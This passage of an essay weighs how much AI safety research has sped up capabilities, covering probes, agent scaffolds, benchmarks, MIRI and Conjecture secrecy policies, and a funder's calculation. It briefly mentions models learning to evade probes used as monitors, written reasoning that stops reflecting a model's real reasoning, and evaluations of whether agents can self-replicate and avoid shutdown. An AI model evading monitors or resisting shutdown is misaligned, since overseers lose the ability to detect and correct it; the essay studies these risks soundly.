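This shift probably reduces the kind of spillover that led to H3, because the induction head paper came from trying to explain models' mechanisms. But basic research continues, and H3 needed only a shallow finding. Monitoring does less for general capabilities, since detecting a hidden plan doesn't make a model reason better. It mainly helps commercially, by letting a company release a model it would otherwise hold back. Tracing faults to their causes is closer to product development, because developers will use the results to fix the next model.

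A developer can use the same probe to monitor a model or to reward it during training, so monitoring and training work are hard to separate. Anthropic has a reason to keep the two uses apart, because training a model against a probe could teach the model to evade it, making the probe worthless as a monitor. As companies retreat from seeking complete explanations of models, they leave more of that work to universities and nonprofits. A grant for that work is now less likely to replace company money, so it would add more to safety but also be responsible for more of any resulting capabilities spillover.

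## Agent scaffolding and agent benchmarks

Scaffolding lets a model do more without changing the model. In 2023 safety researchers wrote scaffolds to find out what language models could do, and at first published few details about the scaffolds. Agents have since become the AI industry's main product, so a funder that declines to support this work today prevents much less capabilities progress than it could have then.

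### From a model to an agent

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery, and its owner asks a language model to fix the bug. A model on its own has to answer in a single reply without access to the shop's code, so it writes a fix for a common cause of such bugs, which may not fit this one.

With a loop and some tools, the model can inspect the files itself. A short program runs each command the model writes and pastes the result back into the conversation. The model lists the files, opens the one that handles checkout, runs the shop's tests and sees one fail. It edits the file and reruns the tests, repeating both steps until the tests pass. ReAct, a common and very simple scaffold, is little more than this cycle of acting and looking at the result.

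Longer tasks need memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends it the history each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, then over n steps the model reads a total of

1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, which is 210,000 for 20 steps and about 5 million for 100. The history can also outgrow the amount of text the model accepts. Many scaffolds therefore replace old steps with summaries, or tell the model to keep a to-do list.

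A scaffold can also call helper models, often copies of the same model. One copy might search the shop's code for every place that adds a delivery charge and report only what it found. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the testing group METR (called ARC Evals until late 2023), describes a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before every action, one copy gives strategic advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

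### Why safety researchers built agents

A model that can only write replies can't copy itself to another computer, so evaluators learn little from a chat window about whether it could do so as an agent. Barnes explains in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* that METR's evaluators wrote a small amount of code to turn a model into something more like an agent. They then tested whether it could replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Other researchers liked scaffolds because they leave a readable record. In the example above, the shop's owner can follow every command but not what happens inside the network.

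Evaluators need good scaffolds to avoid underestimating a model, but building them looked risky because a better scaffold also makes a more capable agent. Anyone with access to the model can use the design without paying for a training run. When ARC Evals described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents.

### The 2023 estimate

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put a size on such additions. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy. Their measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the help of a scaffold, and a model without the scaffold would need computation C′ to reach the same score, then

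compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold raised the score as much as five times the training computation would have. Most of the techniques they examined, which included tools, prompts and fine-tuning as well as scaffolds, had gains above 5, and some above 20. Their only figure for agents was a gain of more than 10 for a scaffold called LATS on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. LATS cost about 80 times as much to run as a plain prompt.

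These figures are now old, and they were rough even when published. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often could calculate only a lower bound from other people's results. They also warned that a gain on one test doesn't mean a gain on everything, whereas more training computation tends to improve performance broadly. They estimated InstructGPT's gain at above 3,900 for following instructions but found no gain on many other language tests.

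### How much scaffolds add now

Better evidence comes from running one model in several scaffolds. Much of it uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that an agent must fix. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores for older models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports results for seven newer models in three scaffolds, or harnesses, that many programmers use. The last column below compares the odds of success (tasks solved per task failed) in the best and worst scaffolds.

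| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Gaps in percentage points have to shrink as scores approach 100%, but most of the narrowing remains when the scores are compared as odds. The third row mixes two models, and the last row covers 391 tasks, with the hardest left out. On the 45 hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in one scaffold, 37 in another and 38 in the third.

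Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same scaffold, which earlier comparisons had seldom done. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of the hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the test with the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best, but a few pairings of model and scaffold did matter. OpenCode, one of the three scaffolds, trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue replies that had hit a length limit, but it led another scaffold by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

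METR got a similar result on its own tasks. It compared its two general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, and found no significant difference in the length of task that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. People normally use the commercial products interactively, though, while METR's agents work alone.

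Other studies report much larger gaps. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public SWE-bench leaderboard and finds a median spread of 15.6 points between scaffolds on the same model, compared with 12.0 points between models in the same scaffold. But the entries are uncontrolled submissions, and some use old models. One team submitted the same scaffold and model three times, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

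*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a result in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a smaller set of tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another. In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the scaffold could make the same accuracy up to 100 times cheaper, and that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance at a given price than models did. Both results depend on the same weak baseline, a generalist scaffold built for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) that uses one setup for every benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to that baseline. A poor scaffold can evidently severely limit a good model, but this doesn't show that a clever scaffold can add much to an ordinary one.

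The strongest evidence against a general narrowing comes from outside programming. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but found no such pattern. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 28 points from the best scaffold excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, or 14 points counting those runs as failures. However, the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, and Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so a planning scaffold may be making up for the missing reasoning.

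The choice of scaffold affects an agent's token use more than its success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports up to 40-fold differences in tokens used per solved task, with success rates at most 8 points apart. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds. Using fewer tokens is a capability gain for anyone on a budget, since the same money pays for more attempts. But the most token-efficient scaffold differs from model to model, so a saving found with one model may not carry over to the next.

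Evaluators can get close to a model's best performance on programming tasks with software as simple as a loop and a command line. Developers would therefore now learn little from an ordinary scaffold that a funder supports for safety testing. At least for programming, testing a model properly is less likely than it once was to help developers improve it. That risk remains for unusual tasks, where nobody has yet built a good scaffold.

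### Christiano's case for agents

Christiano thought in 2023 that the conflict mattered less than it seemed, because progress on scaffolds might be harmless or even good. He made this argument in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which he wrote at the request of the ARC Evals team, whose parent organisation he ran.

Christiano argued that agents built from language models are unusually safe for their level of ability. Each part does a task that people understand, and the parts communicate in language that people can read. Such an agent takes steps because a person would rate them highly, so nobody has to specify a measurable goal that it could satisfy by cheating. Better scaffolds would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models. He considered a weaker model less likely to deceive its developers, because he thought that risk depended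 on the complexity of whatever training optimises as a whole.

His other reason concerned timing. Companies were spending billions on larger models and, he feared, only millions on agents, which would leave an overhang that later investment could release quickly. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, because the easy improvements would already be gone. He also guessed that a day of safety work is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. In units of present days, the effect is

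−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0.

Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the time recovered from 0 to 0.9 days, so the result could be anywhere from −1 to +0.8. The calculation therefore supports little beyond his ambivalence. He tentatively guessed that better agent design was good on balance, but he would "strongly discourage" anyone from speeding it up for the sake of safety, since capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements.

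He was much more confident about publishing what agents can and can't do. Developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to demonstrated abilities. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any acceleration. People working with language models already had a good feel for what the models could do, so the information would mostly help outsiders. He also doubted that particular inventions made much difference, since several people had independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release.

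### The objections and what happened next

The most serious objection, apparently from Habryka, was that agents would not stay as Christiano described them. Habryka expected developers to train models on long, complicated tasks and reward them for the outcome. Such a model would learn to plan internally, and its written reasoning would reflect its actual reasoning less faithfully. Habryka thought this was among the worst ways to build AI and the fastest way to get useful agents. As far as Habryka knew, splitting a task between copies of a model had hardly ever worked better than a good prompt. Another commenter gave the counterexample of Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent whose scaffold clearly helped, and Habryka accepted it.

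Christiano offered to bet on his view. He predicted that training on outcomes would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than RLHF's, and that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools. He was wrong about training, since DeepSeek's large gains in reasoning came from rewarding correct answers, which also made the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Written reasoning and tools did turn out to matter a great deal, as he predicted, although models now also do more thinking that they don't write down.

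The narrowing gap between scaffolds counts against another part of Christiano's case, his hope that better scaffolds would replace larger models. In programming, the models themselves gained abilities that scaffolds had supplied, until a scaffold with a single command-line tool did about as well as products with many features. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studies how this can happen. It describes experiments that train a student model to reproduce the combined behaviour of a model and its scaffold, and reports that a student of the same size can match a simplified version. Christiano had proposed training models to imitate their scaffolded selves, but he wanted an overseer to judge each action rather than a reward based on results.

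Part of the safety benefit remains, because agents still act through commands that a person or another program can read and block. Gundlach and colleagues point out, however, that a company like Anthropic can train its model inside its own scaffold. The commands stay readable, but a model trained on results chooses between them, as Habryka feared.

Other critics who commented on Christiano's post accepted his conclusion for different reasons or drew narrower limits. One thought the main question was what people would have built anyway. To this commenter, it seemed clearly good to test a copy of ChaosGPT, an agent whose creator had told it to destroy humanity, under controlled conditions, because somebody was going to build one soon. Building a better version that nobody else would have tried was probably a bad idea. Another noted that experience with agents today would make people quicker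 to exploit stronger models later, which reduces the time Christiano expected to recover. A third agreed with him about sharing test results but was much less sure that faster progress on agents was harmless, a coherent position that has held up better than Christiano's full argument.

### Benchmarks as warnings and targets

An agent benchmark is a set of scored tasks. The results can show the public that agents are close to doing something dangerous, but developers can also use the scores as targets. In 2023 Open Philanthropy decided to fund such benchmarks, and it discussed the risk of advancing capabilities more openly than in its later call for technical safety research.

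Ajeya Cotra, who led the programme, expected it to shorten timelines. Benchmarks might reveal profitable uses for agents and attract investment, or help researchers improve their training methods faster. Cotra believed the benefits were larger, but worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever is most optimistic about a risky project goes ahead even though most informed people would not. She therefore polled 47 senior people in AI safety and published the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought the programme was positive or leaned that way, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

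This is good evidence that the plan did not go against the field's opinion, but weaker evidence that it was right. Cotra chose the people to ask, including Christiano, Cotra's spouse. They were also told to ignore other uses of the money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave one of the most favourable answers, thought there was about an even chance that Cotra had something better to work on.

Two of the written answers are more useful than the totals. Habryka's support depended on how much new agent research the money would pay for. Training runs under about $1 million seemed fine to him, but a $5 million run on a large variety of game environments seemed bad. Nate Soares was less worried about spillover than about whether the tests would help. He thought they might create a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do when they showed danger.

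Open Philanthropy then excluded projects whose main aim was to build a better agent, even if the applicants would test it on existing benchmarks. It allowed some improvement as a by-product, since researchers need at least one agent to try out a benchmark. It also suggested keeping some benchmarks unreleased, in a slide on capabilities externalities for its webinar *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*. The programme closed in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

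The forum post *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected that at least two grants had gone to professors who also develop agents. Princeton received about $1.05 million for a software engineering benchmark. Carnegie Mellon received about $550,000 for a benchmark led by Graham Neubig, a co-founder of the company behind the open-source programming agent OpenDevin, since renamed OpenHands. OpenHands has the best score for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 in the table above, but its lead over a minimal scaffold was only 0.8 points. Given that small lead, the grant is unlikely to have had a large effect on what agents could do, even if it helped the company.

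One reply to the critic was that a new benchmark mostly replaces another target that developers would have used, while its value as a warning is new. This is plausible for programming, where developers have plenty of targets, but less plausible for an ability that nobody else measures, because the first good benchmark there provides a new target as well as a new warning.

### Designing a poor target

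A benchmark's design affects how useful it is to developers. Reinforcement learning takes many thousands of attempts, so it works best with tasks that are numerous, cheap to run and scored by a program. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy instead wanted realistic tasks of obvious importance, and would accept a benchmark with only ten or twenty of them, even if each cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run and needed a person to grade it. Such a benchmark can provide good warning while being poorly suited to training. The foundation's stated reason was realism, so any reduction in spillover was a side benefit.

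Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for capability evaluations was mixed in its handling of capabilities externalities. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of specific dangers, such as finding serious security flaws, to tests of general programming. It asked for guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for optimisation, and it wanted private test sets kept out of publications. But it counted finely graded scores and opportunities for feedback during a task as bonuses, and both would help someone training an agent. Its priorities also included tests of whether AI can do AI research, which would give the most important warning of faster progress but measure an ability that developers badly want to improve.

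Evaluators can also limit competition by choosing which results to publish. A commenter on Christiano's post worried that companies would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the highest score on each task. A member of the ARC Evals team replied that the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which made models hard to compare. Reporting results in these ways still informs the public about what AI can do, without giving companies a ranking to advertise.

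According to the 2025 call, the British and American AI safety institutes used benchmarks funded by the first programme to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. How much those benchmarks sped up progress on agents is unknown. Developers had strong commercial reasons to make agents better at programming and web tasks, and were spending far more than the $25 million in grants.

### What abstention can still change

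By 2026 popular scaffolds were getting more than two new versions a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. The study also tracked 35 consecutive versions of one scaffold and found no significant gain in success on a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. If full-time developers gain so little from their own changes, a safety group with a grant to build a general-purpose scaffold is unlikely to speed them up. Spillover is therefore no longer a strong reason to refuse such a grant, though a funder might still refuse because the software already exists.

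Refusing to fund an independent benchmark does more harm. Companies will fund tests that help them sell agents, but they have less reason to fund tests that could show their product is too dangerous to release. In June 2025, for instance, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025) announced $3.39 million for a test of whether models can carry out every stage of a cyberattack. Without such grants, outsiders would depend more on what developers choose to measure and disclose.

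Declining to fund a project can still prevent some spillover if the project would supply something developers lack, such as a large training run for agents, or thousands of automatically graded tasks in AI research or another area where good training tasks are scarce. Even then, the funder can instead pay for the tasks on condition that they stay private, then give a few trusted evaluators access and publish the results. The tasks must also be kept from the developers being tested. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, when it reported that its o3 model scored 25%, where earlier models had scored below 2%.

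Soares's doubt about the benefit matters more now that the spillover from these grants has shrunk. A funder can ask applicants to say who will see a dangerous result and what that person has the power to stop.

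## What caution has cost alignment research

Soares's organisation, MIRI, is the best-documented case of an alignment group holding back most of its work. In November 2018 Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit from doing so. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) calls this policy "nondisclosed-by-default". In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the policy useful, if only because it would generate data about what happens when an organisation adopts one.

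### Why MIRI closed its research

MIRI was doing what Soares calls deconfusion, which means making vague ideas such as "optimisation" precise enough that people can reason about them without talking nonsense. He thought it was hard to predict whether this would help capabilities, and he gave two analogies. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI should spread its theory of alignment widely if it turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but that spreading it might do harm if it turned out to be like probability theory, and that finding out which it was could take years.

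Soares also worried about what publishing did to researchers' thinking. MIRI's staff had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences for capabilities they hadn't yet worked through. He feared that these might include most of the deep ideas MIRI was looking for. Staff reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussions private. Soares also doubted that outsiders would miss much if MIRI didn't publish. He compared its half-formed ideas to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

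MIRI expected that keeping results private would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside feedback, collaborate and raise money. The longer it kept a result private, the more likely somebody else was to waste time rediscovering it. It considered these drawbacks substantial but still expected "a significant net speed-up" in its research. MIRI therefore expected the policy to gain both time and safety progress, rather than trade one for the other.

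### What became of the programme

Two years later Soares wrote that the main programme, which MIRI had started in 2017, had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the programme aimed to find practical foundations for AI that would be easier to align than systems trained in the usual way. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was too slow. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to new projects.

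Secrecy evidently didn't speed up research enough, but slow progress on a very hard problem doesn't show that secrecy slowed it. One predicted drawback, trouble raising money, had not yet appeared in 2020. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million that year, and MIRI had enough support that it held no formal fundraiser that winter.

MIRI also kept publishing some theory, so its published and secret research can be roughly compared. In a comment on *MIRI’s 2025 fundraiser*, an employee, Duncan Sabien, counts the agent foundations research as a clear success because many of its ideas became basic to discussions of agency elsewhere. Those ideas could spread only because people had read them. Sabien says that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing". The push was a long shot, so secrecy may not explain much of the difference. MIRI has since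 put much of its effort into AI governance and public communication, including a book.

### "Overly cautious with infosec"

The most quoted criticism from inside MIRI concerns a later and smaller project. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a published conversation, Kwa said "I think we were overly cautious with infosec [information security]". "We" referred to a team of about six, mostly junior researchers whom Soares mentored between September 2022 and September 2023. Other writers soon repeated the phrase without Kwa's name, and one reply presented it as the view of some alignment researchers about some people at MIRI.

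The team believed that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. They thought this way of thinking might spread through the field to OpenAI if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers. Kwa later concluded that they hadn't had enough evidence for this.

Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because those ideas were close to capabilities insights. The team also shared little with anyone else, because they had to work out how much of an idea came from Soares before they could discuss it. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, who had earlier worked at MIRI, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner had he heard them earlier.

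Kwa afterwards put rough numbers on the danger. There was perhaps a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful. If it was, the chance that it would spread was 15% if the team was careful and 50% if they talked to many people without publishing:

- careful: 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2%
- talking widely: 0.15 × 0.50 = 7.5%

Talking widely therefore added about five percentage points. How much that matters depends on how much harm would have followed, and Kwa admitted that it's hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such cases. Earlier, when Kwa was more confident in the methods, he would have put their usefulness at 45%, which would triple both results.

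Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in 2023, found the rules "basically reasonable" and said they had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of their life. Gillen thought difficulty communicating with Soares had slowed the project by a factor of about two. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and a shortage of concrete problems, so secrecy was at most one cause of the disappointing results. Soares added that he had left decisions about sharing to the team's leader, Vivek Hebbar, and that perhaps not everyone knew this. If so, some members were following stricter rules than Soares had set.

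Kwa would have kept the work open until it started producing impressive results, then closed it. That would have brought in advice when the team most needed it. But as H3 showed, early findings can cause spillover too.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in March 2022, wrote detailed rules for handling "infohazards", by which it meant information that could bring AGI sooner. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* divides projects into secret ones, which only listed individuals may know about; private ones, which members of certain groups may discuss; and public ones. The company did not trust all its staff with every secret because the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it is 21%.

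Anyone at Conjecture could ask for a new project to be secret, and the default was to agree. Releasing a private project was much harder, because it required the consent of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. A commenter warned that consulting outsiders can take months when people expect it to take days. Conjecture acknowledged that nearly all ideas are valuable only because people share them, and that keeping secrets would be emotionally hard for employees who socialized mostly with colleagues.

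Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that most of the organisation's efforts in its first eight months had made no meaningful progress on alignment. As far as Conjecture knew, only one other organisation had adopted a similar policy, and it had done so privately. Conjecture decided to publish faster, except where information was hazardous. However, it blamed its delays on polishing papers for funders and on fear of embarrassment, and much of the research it found disappointing was already public. Open alignment research can also fail, which is another reason not to blame MIRI's failure on secrecy.

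### The case against withdrawal

In October 2023 a forum essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), used MIRI as one of several examples of a wider problem. Its author thought that people worried about AI risk had started to treat slower progress as a goal in itself, and distinguished three ways to pursue it:

- Governments can impose limits, which bind careless developers as well as careful ones.
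- Companies can agree to pause together, but only those that worry about risk will join.
- Individuals can withdraw by leaving capabilities work, avoiding certain alignment topics or keeping their results private.

The essay mainly argues against individual withdrawal. Because only worried people withdraw, AI companies carry on with fewer employees who care about safety and hire fewer alignment researchers. Researchers outside the companies have less computing power, weaker models and less practical knowledge, and developers are less likely to read their work. The author also feared that withdrawal would make warnings about AI less credible, since they get attention partly because leading AI researchers sign them. If worried people leave the field, governments considering a pause will hear from experts who see no need for one.

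The essay quotes Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* as an example of a call for withdrawal. Soares calls pushing the frontier of capabilities "highly anti-social" and asks people to stop, but he addresses only those who do it directly and for its own sake. He explicitly exempts people who advance capabilities as a regrettable side effect of alignment research. Neither his request nor his proposal to keep some interpretability findings private gives funders a reason to refuse alignment work because of spillover.

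The essay is weakest on the benefits of withdrawal. It calls the slowdown minor but gives no estimate. In another forum discussion, an opponent of withdrawal guessed that if a fifth of capabilities researchers moved to alignment, AI would take 5% to 10% longer to arrive. If AGI were otherwise ten years away, that would delay it by six months to a year, which could matter a good deal. An alignment researcher who leaves a paper unpublished would usually delay it far less. The essay's argument is therefore more convincing about alignment research than about jobs in capabilities.

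Steven Byrnes, replying to the essay, accepted many of its points about the downsides of caution but not its advice to stop thinking about timelines. He argued that if faster progress is harmful, people should count that harm even if it is usually small, because some actions speed up progress a lot and improve safety very little. The essay's author answered that withdrawal was not worthwhile on almost any view of how harmful faster progress is. That is hard to establish without an estimate of how much withdrawal would delay progress.

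Another commenter questioned the argument about credibility, saying that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI professors, are persuasive partly because they don't work for a leading AI company. The author replied that Russell and Bengio had earned their standing by publishing the kind of research that newcomers who worry about AI now avoid. Both may be right, since the public can value expertise as well as independence. The commenter's stronger point was that academic reputations take decades to build, so having fewer new professors who worry about AI would make little difference if AGI arrives soon.

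A third commenter thought it was safer to err on the side of caution, because unnecessary caution would slow capabilities research even more than alignment research. This is true only if the abandoned work would have helped capabilities more than alignment, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### The costs one by one

First, caution has led researchers to abandon topics. The best evidence comes from MIRI's staff, who noticed that they were avoiding ideas before anyone had told them to. One forum commenter had several ideas for interpretability research but thought that pursuing them could only shorten AI timelines or leave them unchanged. This evidence is self-reported, and nobody has counted the projects that researchers dropped for this reason.

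Evidence about duplicated work is mixed. Kwa joined MIRI partly in the hope that Soares understood dangers that others were neglecting, then learned that Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center, was already thinking about them. But when Gillen tried to design a simple model of an agent and ran into problems MIRI had already studied, Gillen could recognise them because MIRI had published that work. Both researchers also thought the team had sometimes paid too little attention to existing papers, so publishing doesn't prevent all duplication.

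Secret failures may also discourage people from trying new ideas. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests that people hesitate to propose unusual ideas because they imagine that MIRI has already tried them, failed and not written up the result. A short public list of failed approaches would help with both problems, though it might also reveal what MIRI was trying to do.

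Closed research gets less feedback, and Shlegeris's late criticism of Kwa's project is the clearest example. Donors also have less information for judging the research. A commenter on the 2025 fundraiser asked MIRI to list its projects and their costs, with a general description of any too dangerous to explain. Sabien replied that secrecy was not why MIRI didn't publish complete lists. MIRI wanted donors who would let it try unusual projects without justifying each one. A donor who needs more evidence can reasonably give elsewhere.

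Caution may hurt newcomers the most. The opponent of withdrawal who guessed at the 5% to 10% delay learned machine learning by testing ideas for improving it, most of which failed. Someone who is too cautious to test such ideas learns less, and may also think AGI is closer than it is, because untested ideas look promising. Newcomers can avoid most of this harm by testing their ideas and keeping quiet about any that work surprisingly well.

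Lawrence Chan told the Long-Term Future Fund's critics that some researchers who can't get grants take jobs at AI companies. He was describing a shortage of money, but applicants rejected because their work might advance capabilities face the same choice. The essay's author might welcome this, because it puts another careful person inside an AI company, but a funder trying to slow capabilities would not.

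Finally, a group that publishes little may lose influence. One reader of the essay thought MIRI no longer led the discussion of AI safety, partly because it had published nothing significant since the mid-2010s. The field also grew a lot in those years, so MIRI would probably have lost some of its lead anyway. Another reader thought prioritizing research over communication was a reasonable bet while MIRI was still optimistic about its research.

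### Waiting for others to publish

Byrnes preferred to decide case by case whether to do research and whether to publish it. Byrnes described these decisions as stressful and expected never to know which had been right, but still thought this approach far better than a general rule. In a statement quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, Anthropic described a similar approach. It said it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of acceleration, and has a formal procedure for difficult cases.

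Byrnes also described a type of idea that researchers should clearly keep to themselves. Suppose a researcher has an idea about how AGI might work, and some safety research depends on it. That research will matter only if the idea is true, in which case the researcher expects others to discover and publish it on the way to AGI. The researcher can think about the safety research privately until then and discuss it openly afterward.

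Waiting does have a cost, though. Suppose that others will publish the idea in two years and that AGI will arrive in five. If the researcher stays silent, everyone else has three years to work on the safety problems that depend on it. If the researcher publishes now and this brings AGI forward by a years, they have

5 − a years.

Suppose publishing would bring AGI forward by *a* years. Because others were only two years behind, *a* is probably no more than 2. Publishing gives other researchers 2 − *a* more years on those particular problems, but leaves *a* fewer years for all other safety research. If *a* is close to 2, staying silent gives other safety research nearly two more years and barely reduces the time for work on those problems. If *a* is close to 0, staying silent gains almost no time and delays useful work by two years. Byrnes's advice is best for ideas that would speed up AGI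 considerably and whose safety implications one person can explore alone. It is worse for ideas that would barely affect capabilities but that many safety researchers could build on.

### Research that nobody did

Clark hoped that MIRI's policy would generate data, but outsiders have learned little from it because the results are secret. They can't tell whether the programme found anything useful. If it didn't, secrecy prevented very little acceleration and mainly deprived others of an account of what didn't work. If it found something useful for capabilities, secrecy may have gained valuable time. Even Soares couldn't say why the programme had failed.

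Projects that never started leave even less evidence. A refused proposal may describe what the researcher planned to do, but not what they would have found or who would have used it. RLHF and the induction head paper are easy to criticise because people can trace what followed from them. Nobody can identify a safety method that was never invented because a researcher chose another subject, or a capability that arrived late for the same reason. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, and the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

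Finished work that has been kept secret can still be published later. By late 2023 Kwa was less worried about sharing most of the team's ideas, because a year of effort had produced nothing impressive. MIRI could publish more of what it tried between 2017 and 2020 if it now considers it harmless, and other researchers could then judge how much they had missed.

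## How large the spillover has been

Any estimate of spillover has to rest on work that people published or used. The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Route of spillover | Best evidence of its size | Likely substitute | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | It made ChatGPT more usable, and ChatGPT attracted investment | Guesses that ChatGPT as a whole brought powerful AI forward by 1–4 or 8–16 weeks | Repeated training on answers that people had corrected | OpenAI first, then its rivals |
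| Process supervision | Staff took their experience with them to the o1 project | DeepSeek matched o1 without it | Rewards for correct final answers | Probably OpenAI, a little |
| AI feedback | Models replaced paid raters | Wide use, but no estimate of the time saved | Asking any capable model to compare two answers | Most developers |
| Induction heads | The finding suggested a test that guided new designs, starting with H3 | Layers with a related ancestry in several leading open models | Studying models' errors on ordinary text | Developers of open models such as Kimi and Qwen |
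| Internal signals in training | Probes supplied a cheap reward | Rewards about 90 times cheaper than a web-search grader in one experiment | AI judges | Mostly Goodfire so far |
| Agent scaffolds | Software got more out of the same model | A 2-point gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds for Claude Opus 5.5 | Commercial scaffolds | Agent developers and their customers |
| Agent benchmarks | Scores gave developers a target | No estimate | Companies' own tests | Agent developers, but also outside evaluators |

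Only RLHF's spillover has been estimated in weeks, and that estimate is for ChatGPT, which also had many other causes. Most of the effect came from the money and competition that followed ChatGPT, which comparing the model before and after RLHF would not have measured. In every case developers had a substitute or would probably have found one, so the spillover is the time they gained. How much time depends on how developed the substitute was. Anyone can now download a good scaffold, whereas in 2017 nobody had a working alternative to RLHF for language models.

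The table also includes only cases that people noticed. A typical safety project leaves no trace in any product, so the table overstates the spillover from an average grant. It could still understate the total, because a company that uses an idea from a safety paper in a secret training method has no reason to disclose it.

### The calculation a funder needs

A funder has to decide about a grant before anyone knows what the researchers will find. For a single grant,

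net value = safety benefit − expected acceleration × harm per unit of acceleration.

This example applies the subtraction Christiano proposed to a hypothetical grant that pays five safety researchers for a year. All the numbers are assumptions.

- The world has 20,000 capabilities researchers who contribute equally to progress. Each of the five is a tenth as effective at advancing capabilities as one of them, so together they do half of one person's work. They speed up progress by 0.5/20,000 of a year, or about 13 minutes.
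- There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the five find something that brings capabilities forward by ten days, even after allowing for what others would have found. That adds 0.001 × 10 days, or about 14 minutes.
- The five belong to a field of 1,000 equally productive safety researchers. They therefore add 5/1,000 of a year of safety progress, which is about 1.8 days, or 2,628 minutes.

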